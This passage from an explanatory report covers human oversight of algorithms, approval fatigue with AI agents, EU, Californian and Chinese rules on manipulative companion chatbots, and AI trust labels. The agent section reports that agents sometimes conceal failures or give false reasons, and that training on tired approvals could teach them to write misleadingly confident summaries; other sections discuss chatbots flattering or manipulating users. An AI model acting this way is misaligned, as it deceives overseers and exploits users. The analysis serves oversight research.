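This is a little unfair to the court. A judge can consider a score without letting it determine the sentence, and a court can find that a score made no difference in one case without ruling that scores may never make a difference. Green's other criticism is stronger. The court had serious doubts about the tool's accuracy and its effect on defendants' rights, and it responded by trusting judges to correct the tool, without evidence that they could.

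Oversight also makes it easier to shift blame. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it, mostly on Black suspects. One could defend such a system as a source of tips only if officers checked the tips carefully, which they did not do in this case.

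Green accepts that training and better design could improve oversight somewhat, but argues that even perfect overseers would make it harder to oppose systems, such as mass surveillance, that are unjust for reasons other than error. That is true, but any safeguard makes a practice more acceptable, and if the safeguard works, some of that acceptance is deserved. This part of the argument should persuade people who already think a system would be wrong even if it made no mistakes. For an ordinary benefits calculation, it matters much more whether oversight works.

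### Justify the system first, then seek approval

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm for important decisions in two stages before the algorithm is used. The proposal would neither ban all algorithms nor let them run alone.

In the first stage, the agency publishes a written justification. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with higher stakes requiring a higher standard. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness on the task, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development.

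| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on laypeople, then testing the professionals who would use the system, and adopting it only if it improves their decisions. After adoption, the agency would keep checking, for instance, whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

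In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can refuse approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has done this for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must submit a report on the proposed uses and impacts, which the city council discusses at a public meeting before it votes. American federal agencies could use their existing procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version takes account of them.

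Robodebt gives some reason to think this would work. The proposal ministers saw didn't mention income averaging. A public justification would have had to describe the method, and a welfare lawyer or a student with a summer job could have pointed out the problem. The Dutch case is less encouraging, because parliament had passed the harsh repayment rules, and an elected body that wants to be tough on fraud may approve a system because it is harsh.

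Green acknowledges that properly involving the public is still an unsolved problem. Few people will read a technical report about a benefits algorithm, and those who do may not be the people it affects. The experiments are also difficult, because results with laypeople may not carry over to experienced staff. If an agency updates its model every few months, someone has to decide when the old approval no longer counts.

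The proposal also requires proof that the algorithm works, while officials can carry on untested. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 valid claims, and a machine would wrongly refuse six. With 10,000 valid claims a year, each year of testing and debate leads to 600 more wrongful refusals than using the machine would. Testing is still worthwhile because the agency can't know these figures without it, but the agency should test its officials in the same way.

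Green's alternative is designed for governments. A bank's customers don't elect anyone who could vote on its credit-scoring system, but a regulator could still require evidence that the bank's clerks improve its decisions.

### The EDPS's conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS shares much of Green's scepticism, but its 2025 report concentrates on making oversight work. It adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues:

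- The system gives the overseer a way to intervene and override it.
- The overseer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- The overseer has agency, meaning real freedom to override when appropriate.
- The overseer has "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two conditions and part of the third, since they require authority but don't address managers who punish people for using it. They don't cover intentions, which may be a serious omission. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to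 put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A clerk who thinks her job is to protect the bank won't help an applicant with an unfair score, even if she understands how the score works.

The EDPS therefore puts much of the responsibility on organisations. It wants them to give staff enough time, show them real examples of system failures during training, and look for the causes of an accident before blaming the person at the controls. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself. Outside auditors should regularly check how staff use the system.

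One way to keep overseers alert is to give them errors to find. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This helps because real threats are too rare to hold anyone's attention, and screeners would otherwise seldom learn what they had missed. A bank can do the same with planted loan files, though a convincing wrong credit score is harder to make than a picture of a gun.

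When there are too many decisions to review each one, staff can check a sample and look more closely at risky or uncertain cases. The EDPS warns that these checks usually happen after the decisions have taken effect.

The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. How much this helps depends on whether the two people judge separately. Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms 30% of false facial matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent and both must confirm a match, 9% of the false matches get through and almost 10% of the true ones are rejected. But if the second officer sees the first one's approval and simply agrees, 30% of the false matches still get through, so the word "separately" in Article 14 is important. Even officers who judge separately may make the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same two faces.

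Johann Laux makes a more ambitious proposal, that institutions should assume overseers can be biased or self-interested. He would have overseers rotate, decide in groups and hold narrowly defined powers, and would let people challenge the oversight in court. This could reduce the influence of an employer's interests, but rotation also removes people once they have learned where a system tends to fail.

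### Agents that wear down their overseers

AI agents make oversight harder because they take many steps and can ask for approval at each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking "approve" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

Suppose a bank's agent handles 80 loans a day and asks a clerk to approve six steps for each. She gets 480 requests, or one a minute over an eight-hour day. To judge whether the agent should query a particular register, she may need to know its plan, what it has already done and what the query will cause it to do next. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it. Its account of its work may also be misleading, because agents sometimes conceal failures or give false reasons for their actions.

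Mitchell and colleagues summarise the longer-term problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who only approve an agent's work get out of practice, which is Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applied to office work. Programmers who supervise coding agents, for example, have come to trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

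Poor oversight could then make the agents worse too:

1. A tired overseer quickly approves plans that sound confident.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes and uses them to train the agent.
3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.
4. These summaries make it even less likely that the next overseer looks closely.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, which is plausible because people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them. But it occurs only if developers treat approval as a sign of quality. A developer who regularly had experts re-examine a sample of approved actions could tell good work from work that was merely approved.

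The evidence that supervising agents causes lasting damage is limited. Some of it is programmers' own reports, and some comes from other kinds of automation or from studies of people who used chatbots to write essays. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no significant loss of skill once doctors stopped using AI. Approval fatigue can occur without lasting damage, however, because even a clerk who had lost no skill would struggle to make 480 careful decisions a day.

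The paper's remedies address both problems. Developers can let the agent do harmless steps alone and group the others for review. If the clerk reviews all the steps of a loan together, she has six minutes per loan instead of one minute per step. But the bank then has to decide correctly which steps are harmless, and some steps need review before the agent continues. For example, an agent shouldn't send the contract before the clerk has looked at the interest rate. For such steps, Mitchell and colleagues recommend action gating, which stops the agent until someone has explicitly verified the action.

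Other remedies deliberately require more effort from the clerk. The agent could ask her what evidence would change her mind, or have her record her own view before she sees its recommendation. Recording a view first reduced overreliance in some experiments but increased it in the one by Spillner and colleagues.

Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do some of the work without AI. They can also make sure that overseers don't benefit from approving things, for instance by dropping targets for the number of completed loans. They can measure the oversight itself, too. If a clerk spends less and less time on each review while her approval rate stays the same, she may have stopped checking, and her employer can plant errors to find out. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such measurement is workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data,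 and that people may start working towards the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that the bank times her reviews can leave a file open without reading it.

The paper also responds to three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Explanations and logs help, but someone still has to be alert enough to read them.

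The third objection is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this objection relies on future advances, and that agents won't learn to behave well if developers train them on the approvals of tired people. More reliable agents would strengthen the objection for routine work, because each check would find fewer errors. They would strengthen it less for rare actions with very serious consequences, where a single error could do enough harm to justify years of checking.

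### Colleagues, managers and regulators

Most of these proposals concern one person and one machine. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends more on relationships between people. The essay draws on Pakarinen and Huising's finding that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction with others. A clerk who is unsure about the surgeon's short employment record might once have asked a colleague. If a precise-looking score makes asking seem unnecessary, both lose a chance to learn.

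Banks also wants the people who use a system to work with its developers, and considers their relationships with the people their decisions affect. The clerk may know that the "time in current job" field causes errors in the model's assessments of hospital doctors, but her knowledge helps other applicants only if she can tell someone who can change the model. Reporting the problem seems a better use of what she knows than correcting the same error every week.

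The essay offers little direct evidence that these relationships improve oversight. It cites research on flattering chatbots to suggest that professionals may become less willing to accept criticism, but that research didn't study professionals checking a system's output. A bank could test the idea fairly cheaply by having clerks in some branches discuss difficult cases every week, then comparing how many planted errors they catch with how many clerks in other branches catch.

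In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. The AI Act already partly allows for this. A bank that complies with the financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the Act's general duty to monitor a high-risk system, though it must still assign trained people to oversee the system.

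Making a bank answerable for results has two advantages over requiring a clerk to take part in every decision. The bank can choose whether to spend its money on reviewers, a better model or a team that handles appeals, and its managers can't easily blame the clerk. But this works only if somebody can see the harm, and wrongly refused loans normally stay hidden. To find them, the bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though some of those loans would go bad. A regulator interested mainly in the bank's stability has little reason to require this.

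## Rules for people who hand over their own choices

A bank that refuses a loan application is accountable to the applicant, but a man who asks a chatbot whether he should borrow €10,000 has much less protection. Nobody has made a decision about him, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not conversations about whether to take on debt. If he follows bad advice, he may end up worse off than someone the bank turned down.

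When someone asks a machine whether to borrow money, the law can hardly make that decision for him. It could protect the way he reaches his decision and his ability to stop asking the machine. Ordinary consumer law already forbids traders to mislead him, but it is less clear what else he needs protection from.

### Persuasion, manipulation and delegation

Persuading someone means giving them reasons they can examine. The chatbot might tell the man that borrowing €10,000 at 8% over five years will cost him about €2,170 in interest, and argue that he should save up instead. He can check the sum and disagree with the conclusion.

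Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgment or exploiting a weakness in it. For example, a lender's chatbot might have learned that a man borrows more readily when he feels ashamed, so late in the evening it mentions his friends' cars and then shows him an offer. This can be manipulation even if everything the chatbot tells him is true. A rough test, much like Christman's test for values, is whether the influence would still work if he saw how it worked, though people who know exactly how advertising works still respond to it.

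A man may freely choose to delegate a decision, for example by telling an AI agent to move his savings every January to whichever bank pays the most interest. He never learns the reasons for any particular move, so he thinks about it less than he would if someone had persuaded him to make it. A law against manipulation should still allow this kind of delegation, because he set the aim and can cancel the instruction.

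### The ban on manipulation in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Its first clause applies only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
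4. They therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The provider doesn't have to intend harm, because an effect is enough. But the word "purposefully" makes this less clear. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking and it learns to make them feel guilty for leaving, a court could see this as either a manipulative technique or an accident.

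The fourth element is hard for any single victim to prove. Suppose a lender tests two versions of its chatbot on 10,000 people each, and 300 people borrow after neutral advice and 400 after the shaming version. About 100 of those 400 borrowed because of the manipulation, but nobody can tell which 100, so each borrower who blamed the chatbot would have only a one-in-four chance of being right. An authority that obtained the test results could make a much stronger case because it could show the technique's effect on the whole group.

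The Act also sets a harm threshold. Its preamble refers to sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and accepts that harm can build up over time. An unnecessary €2,170 in interest might count for a man who earns €1,500 a month, but a €10 monthly subscription that he wouldn't otherwise have bought probably wouldn't. If 200,000 people bought one, they would lose €2 million a month in total, and an authority could argue that this is significant harm to a group, but it might not win. A gradual change in someone's aims is even harder to classify as significant harm, because the person may be healthy, no poorer and content.

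A separate clause prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof of a manipulative technique, but it does require materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, and it mentions only harm to individuals. A system that picked out people behind on their rent and pushed expensive loans at them could qualify. Loneliness isn't on the list, though a lawyer might argue that a recent widower is in a specific social situation.

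Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so there is good reason not to apply it to every pushy advertisement. But lawmakers could also have defined the forbidden conduct more narrowly and dropped the harm requirement, as they did in the 2026 amendment (summarised by the law firm Cooley). Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can breach this ban just by selling a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

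### A weaker duty of AI literacy

People who understand how chatbots work may be harder to manipulate. Article 4 of the AI Act deals with AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It concerns the staff of providers and deployers and others who operate systems for them, and has never required companies to teach their customers.

The 2026 amendment weakened even this duty. According to Cooley, it replaced "ensure" with wording that has the European Commission and member states "support and facilitate" firms' efforts. Cooley thinks the substance of the duty remains but firms have less to prove. The change makes little difference to the man with the chatbot.

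### California's two laws on companion chatbots

California regulates chatbot conversations more closely than the EU does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with adaptive, human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol against content that encourages suicide. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

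An earlier version was stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required reminders for every user and reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, like those from slot machines. It would also have required operators to take steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. None of these requirements remained for adults.

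On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it bears the name of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives children these default settings from 1 July 2027:

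- at most one hour in a single session and two hours a day
- no push notifications
- no memory that carries over from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16

Only a parent can change the defaults. Operators must also provide usage reminders. They must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, claiming to have feelings, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. Penalties can reach $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

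Operators must determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities rather than its purpose, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

The law has two gaps. It deletes the three-hour reminder on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace it start six months later. In the meantime, operators apparently have no duty under either law to remind children to take breaks. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who used chatbots from three companies could spend six hours a day with them.

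### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, protect adults too. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), Beijing aimed to curb emotional dependency on companion bots.

*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, shows that the Measures address dependence directly. Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' own legitimate interests. Nor may they make replacing people's social contacts a goal of the service.

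When a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as a duty only towards users who show signs of dependence, but the translated article applies it to all users. When a user asks to leave, the provider must let them do so at once and can't prolong the conversation. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

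The fines are low, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. A large company would worry more about the authorities' power to shut the service down. Latham & Watkins think the Measures probably don't apply to foreign providers.

### Do break reminders work?

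Research on gambling and video games gives some idea of what to expect from reminders and time limits. In 2014 Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied an online slot machine that began showing players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but they were still only around 1% of those who got that far. A similar message in a chatbot might help a few people and be a minor nuisance to the rest.

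Strict limits can also have less effect than intended. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. In a 2023 study, David Zendle and colleagues analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common after the restriction. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so they might have missed a fall among children. China has since tightened the limit. Still, children who borrow a parent's account for games could do the same for chatbots.

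A reminder based on continuous use also misses the common pattern of heavy daily use in shorter sessions. The woman with the troubled marriage could talk to her chatbot for 90 minutes every evening, more than ten hours a week, without ever seeing China's two-hour message. A better trigger might be an increase over time, such as from an hour a week to an hour a day.

### Emotional dependence and dependence on advice

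These rules mostly concern emotional dependence. The Chinese Measures exclude question-answering services and work assistants unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The Californian definition is broad enough to include a general chatbot that a teenager uses for advice, and the time limits would then apply whatever the topic of conversation. Adam's Law also requires operators to prevent chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless regulators have approved the chatbot as a medical device. But no provision in either place is aimed at an adult who gradually stops making financial or career decisions without a machine.

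| User | EU, Article 5 | California, from July 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 14-year-old with a virtual partner | Protection only from manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm | Time limits and measures against simulated romance | A ban on the service |
| An adult who talks to a companion every evening | The same | A notice if they could mistake it for a person, and a suicide protocol | Reminders, easy exit and a ban on inducing dependence |
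| An adult who asks a chatbot about every large purchase | The same | At most the same | Nothing, unless the service also offers emotional interaction |

This order of priorities is understandable, since a suicidal teenager is in far more danger than a man who can't choose a washing machine. It is also easier to forbid a chatbot from claiming to love someone than to say how much advice is too much. But a man who hands over all his financial decisions might lose his savings, and a break every two hours wouldn't prevent that.

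### The objection from paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the state may restrict what adults do only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot usually harms nobody else, and for a widower with no family nearby, the alternative may be being alone. An adult who lets an agent choose his pension fund may have better uses for his time than comparing funds.

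A government that protects people's aims from companies may also want to choose those aims itself. China's Measures ban both manipulation and content that conflicts with "socialist core values". *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison from Fudan University based on the Chinese draft, describes the American approach as leaving artificial relationships to individual choice except in extreme cases such as suicide, and the Chinese approach as assuming that users are vulnerable and building social values into the rules.

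One reply is that many of these rules only make people's consent better informed. Mill himself thought a bystander could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger, he should normally be free to cross. On this view, a reminder is hardly paternalistic, but a compulsory time limit for adults is. But people usually consent when they sign up, before they know what months of use will do to them. A service could ask for consent again later, and tell a user that he consulted it on 40 purchases last month, compared with three in his first month. If he read this and carried on, the argument from consent would give no reason to stop him.

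Mill also argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, since they would be using their freedom to give it up. Asking a chatbot for advice is nothing like slavery, but by the same reasoning people should be free to hand over a choice as long as they can take it back, which supports China's rule on exit.

The objection is much weaker for children, whom Mill excluded. Newsom defended the Californian laws by saying that parents "can't compete with the algorithms", according to Lecher. But protecting children also affects adults, who may need a face scan or identification to use a chatbot without restrictions. Adam's Law also gives a 17-year-old the same time limits as a seven-year-old, and a 17-year-old with no linked parental account can't change them.

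The remaining reply is that companies may profit from heavy use, so the state isn't protecting people only from themselves. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a co-author of Adam's Law, claimed in a press release from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) that these platforms are "designed to create dependency". This is a campaigning statement, not evidence of what any company intended. An analysis for the California Legislature made the more modest point that tactics for drawing users back can amount to emotional manipulation of lonely people and deepen their dependency.

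A company's interest in keeping people talking to its chatbot depends on who pays. A company that sells advertising earns more with every extra minute. One that charges €20 a month loses money on a subscriber who sends 3,000 messages in a month if each costs it one cent. It still wants him to keep subscribing, which may mean making him feel that he can't do without it. The profit motive is therefore a better reason to regulate what companies do to adults, such as making it hard for them to leave, than to limit how long adults may talk.

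### Letting people choose their algorithms

Dowding and Taylor, drawing on principal–agent theory, recommend that the law also help people find machines that serve them well. They call many algorithms "double agents" because they serve both the user and the company. A shopping site, for example, can steer customers towards products with a higher markup instead of those that suit them best.

This is hard for users to detect because companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and the largest systems are too complex even for experts to follow. An algorithm can also go wrong without any conflict of interest. Dowding and Taylor imagine a viewer who thinks he likes exciting films, while the algorithm makes its selections by pictures of flames and damaged buildings, which predict his choices better. Both criteria usually lead to the same action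 films, but the algorithm might also offer him a documentary about forest fires. He can tell whether he enjoys his evenings more than before, but not whether they could be better still, or whether the algorithm is changing him.

Dowding and Taylor think evaluation matters more here than explanation. Airline passengers don't understand the aircraft and rely on safety standards and the people who enforce them. Similarly, users need several algorithms to choose from and someone trustworthy to compare them. An evaluator can do this by testing the algorithms' results, without knowing how they work. In a study of American employers, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictional CVs that differed only in the name, and found that applicants with stereotypically white names got 50% more interview invitations than those with stereotypically Black names. A consumer organisation could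 likewise send 1,000 invented borrowers to five financial chatbots. If one chatbot's recommendations cost on average €40 more than the cheapest suitable loan and another's cost €310 more, users would know which to avoid without understanding either.

Governments would support this by enforcing competition law, requiring companies to publish basic performance figures and giving independent auditors access. People could also learn from friends who use a different system, much as voters follow the endorsements of people they trust. Adults would still decide how much to delegate, so this approach largely avoids the paternalism objection. It is also well suited to dependence on advice, unlike the rules on companion chatbots.

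A general rating can't show whether a chatbot suits one person's aims, as Dowding and Taylor acknowledge. The evaluator may also have a conflict of interest, for instance if a comparison website earns commission from the companies it ranks. Five chatbots built on the same model could share the same faults. People may also be reluctant to switch from a chatbot that has years of their conversations, although China's Measures help a little by letting users copy and delete their records.

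Competition may make matters worse if people choose chatbots that flatter them. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted such models, so a company that made its chatbot more candid could lose customers. A rating based on users' satisfaction would reward flattery. An evaluator would have to measure something that users can't easily see, such as how often a chatbot tells mistaken users that they are wrong.

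## Labels that inform users

An evaluator who measured how often five chatbots flatter mistaken users would still have to get the result to the man who is choosing between them. A label is the usual answer. Three kinds exist for automated systems:

- A notice tells people that a machine is involved, such as a line in a chat window stating that an AI system writes the replies.
- A seal tells them that a service has passed a check. Like the organic label on a carton of milk, it is either there or not.
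- A graded label compares services on a scale, as the EU's energy label does for fridges.

### Notices that a machine is involved

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, in force since August 2026, covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. They can omit the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it probably would be on a website that offers a famous chatbot by name. A bank's chatbot that answers customers as "Anna" needs a notice. Some systems used against crime are also exempt. Other parts of Article 50 require the marking of synthetic media and the disclosure of deepfakes.

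Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, a deployer that uses one of the Act's listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. This covers a woman whose loan application is scored by such a system. Article 50(1) doesn't cover her if she only fills in a form, because she isn't interacting directly with the system. Unlike the GDPR's duty to disclose solely automated decisions, the duty in Article 26(11) also applies when a clerk makes the decision with the system's help.

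This second duty starts only in December 2027, along with the other rules for listed high-risk uses. The Act doesn't prescribe a form for the notice. Its preamble suggests that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but a bank might still try to put it in the terms and conditions, where few applicants would see it.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI seems to do very little for people who already know that. In an experiment described in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a plain notice that it was an AI, and the rest saw a warning that it tended to flatter, with or without a description of how flattery can affect people. The plain notice did not significantly change any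 of the participants' opinions of the chatbot.

The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral judgment, but only by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. An average person who had seen a warning trusted it about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of those who hadn't. Those who saw a warning also thought the chatbot less objective and were slightly less inclined to use it again. But they felt just as understood and cared for, and the warnings had a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

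Notices can still be useful. Nearly everyone in the experiment presumably knew what they were talking to, but not everyone who writes to Anna does. The notice to a loan applicant is meant to let her use her other rights, not to change her opinion of the bank's software, so the way to test it would be to count how many more people ask for an explanation or contest a refusal.

### The Swiss Digital Trust Label

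The best-documented seal for digital services comes from Switzerland. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation in Geneva, launched its Digital Trust Label in January 2022 with help from the Lausanne technical university EPFL. EPFL's *A label for digital responsibility* compares it to an organic label combined with a nutrition table. The Swiss label applies to a single service, such as an app or website, not the whole company.

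At launch a service had to meet 35 criteria in four groups: 12 on security, eight on data protection, nine on reliability and six on "fair user interaction". Most of them concern matters such as encryption, passwords and consent. The change log in *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) preserves the two that dealt specifically with automated decisions:

- The provider had to tell users clearly when they were dealing with an automated decision, which of their data it processed, why it used an algorithm, and what the risks and limitations were.
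- The provider had to have ways of assessing the algorithm's robustness, resilience and accuracy, and had to let users ask one of its representatives to review and validate the output.

The right to a review is broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies regardless of whether the decision has serious effects or a clerk took part. But a representative could "validate" an output without examining it, and the criterion doesn't require that she be able to change it. The provider must also be able to measure accuracy, but it doesn't have to meet a minimum or show users the figure.

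A revision in June 2024 raised the number of criteria to 43, mostly to deal with generative AI. Providers now have to make users aware of contexts in which the AI might be unreliable, and interfaces must not encourage overreliance. Another criterion, which the revision did not change, forbids services designed "to exclusively cause user addiction". Few services could fail this criterion, because even addictive ones usually have another purpose, such as taking payments.

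Certification is voluntary. According to *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), an outside auditor checks the service against every criterion, a committee of experts reviews the report, and the company fixes whatever fell short. The company can then use the label for three years, with two further audits in that time.

The insurer Swiss Re and the telecoms company Swisscom were the first holders of the label. Zahn (2022), in *WEF 2022*, counted five Swiss companies with a labelled service by May 2022 and another 14 that had committed to getting one that year. Swiss Post, Cisco and the German insurance firm wefox joined later, according to SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025). SGS, a large Swiss testing and certification company that had long carried out the audits, took over the whole label from the foundation in January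 2025.

SGS still offers the label, but it is unclear how many companies have applied. SGS's page advertising the service, *Digital Trust Label Certification*, lists no current holders and still refers to 35 criteria. The labels from early 2022 would have expired in early 2025 unless the companies renewed them.

The handover also put SGS, a company that earns money from audits, in charge of the label. SGS has a reputation to protect, and a panel of experts reviews its findings. However, when Scharowski and colleagues asked a sample of Swiss residents before the handover who should award such labels, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company.

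People must also recognise a seal for it to work. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* mentions more than 50 similar projects around the world. One person Scharowski and colleagues interviewed complained that there were already about 20 organic labels, which shoppers could hardly tell apart.

### A traffic light for AI

A missing seal is hard to interpret, because the service may have failed the audit or the company may never have applied. A graded label can in principle avoid this, because a bad service gets a bad grade instead of no label.

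In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a label of this kind, inspired by Nutri-Score, the European food label that grades nutritional value by colour. The label was a horizontal traffic light that showed green, yellow or red for high, intermediate or low trustworthiness. The grade supposedly combined seven criteria from a European Commission expert group. One hundred people from Germany and Austria rated 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a label and some without.

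People trusted products with better grades more, and were more willing to use and pay for them. Advertising slogans made no difference. Participants who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the grades, trusting green products more and red ones less than other participants did.

People rated products without a label about the same as yellow ones. If shoppers do this in real life, a voluntary graded label won't work. Makers of red products would do better to leave the label off and pass for yellow, and makers of yellow products would gain nothing by paying for an audit. Only green labels would appear in shops, making the graded label in effect a seal. So a graded label probably has to be compulsory, as the EU's energy label is.

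A label also needs something to measure. A fridge's energy label is based on electricity consumption under standard conditions. Pfeuffer deliberately told participants nothing about the thresholds between the colours, and thinks objective criteria for setting them don't yet exist. Combining seven criteria also hides differences that matter. A chatbot that protects its users' data perfectly but gives terrible financial advice might get the same yellow rating as one that gives excellent advice but sells the data.

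### Do seals make people trust a system?

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, whom a market research firm had chosen to match the Swiss population by age and gender. Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Respondents rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the Swiss label, and then rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

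Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI also rose, especially for hiring, where it went from 36 to 64. Seventy-one percent said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label.

These gains may overstate the label's effect. The same people gave both ratings a few minutes apart, with an introduction to the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group gave a second rating without seeing the label. The label's owner also contributed 2,500 francs towards the sample, though it had no part in the design or analysis.

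The interviews suggest that people don't always know what they are trusting. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood the label's security criteria as its designers intended, but only two did so for "fair user interaction", the group of criteria that covers automated decisions. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". One wanted to know whether the AI had been right 99% or 80% of the time.

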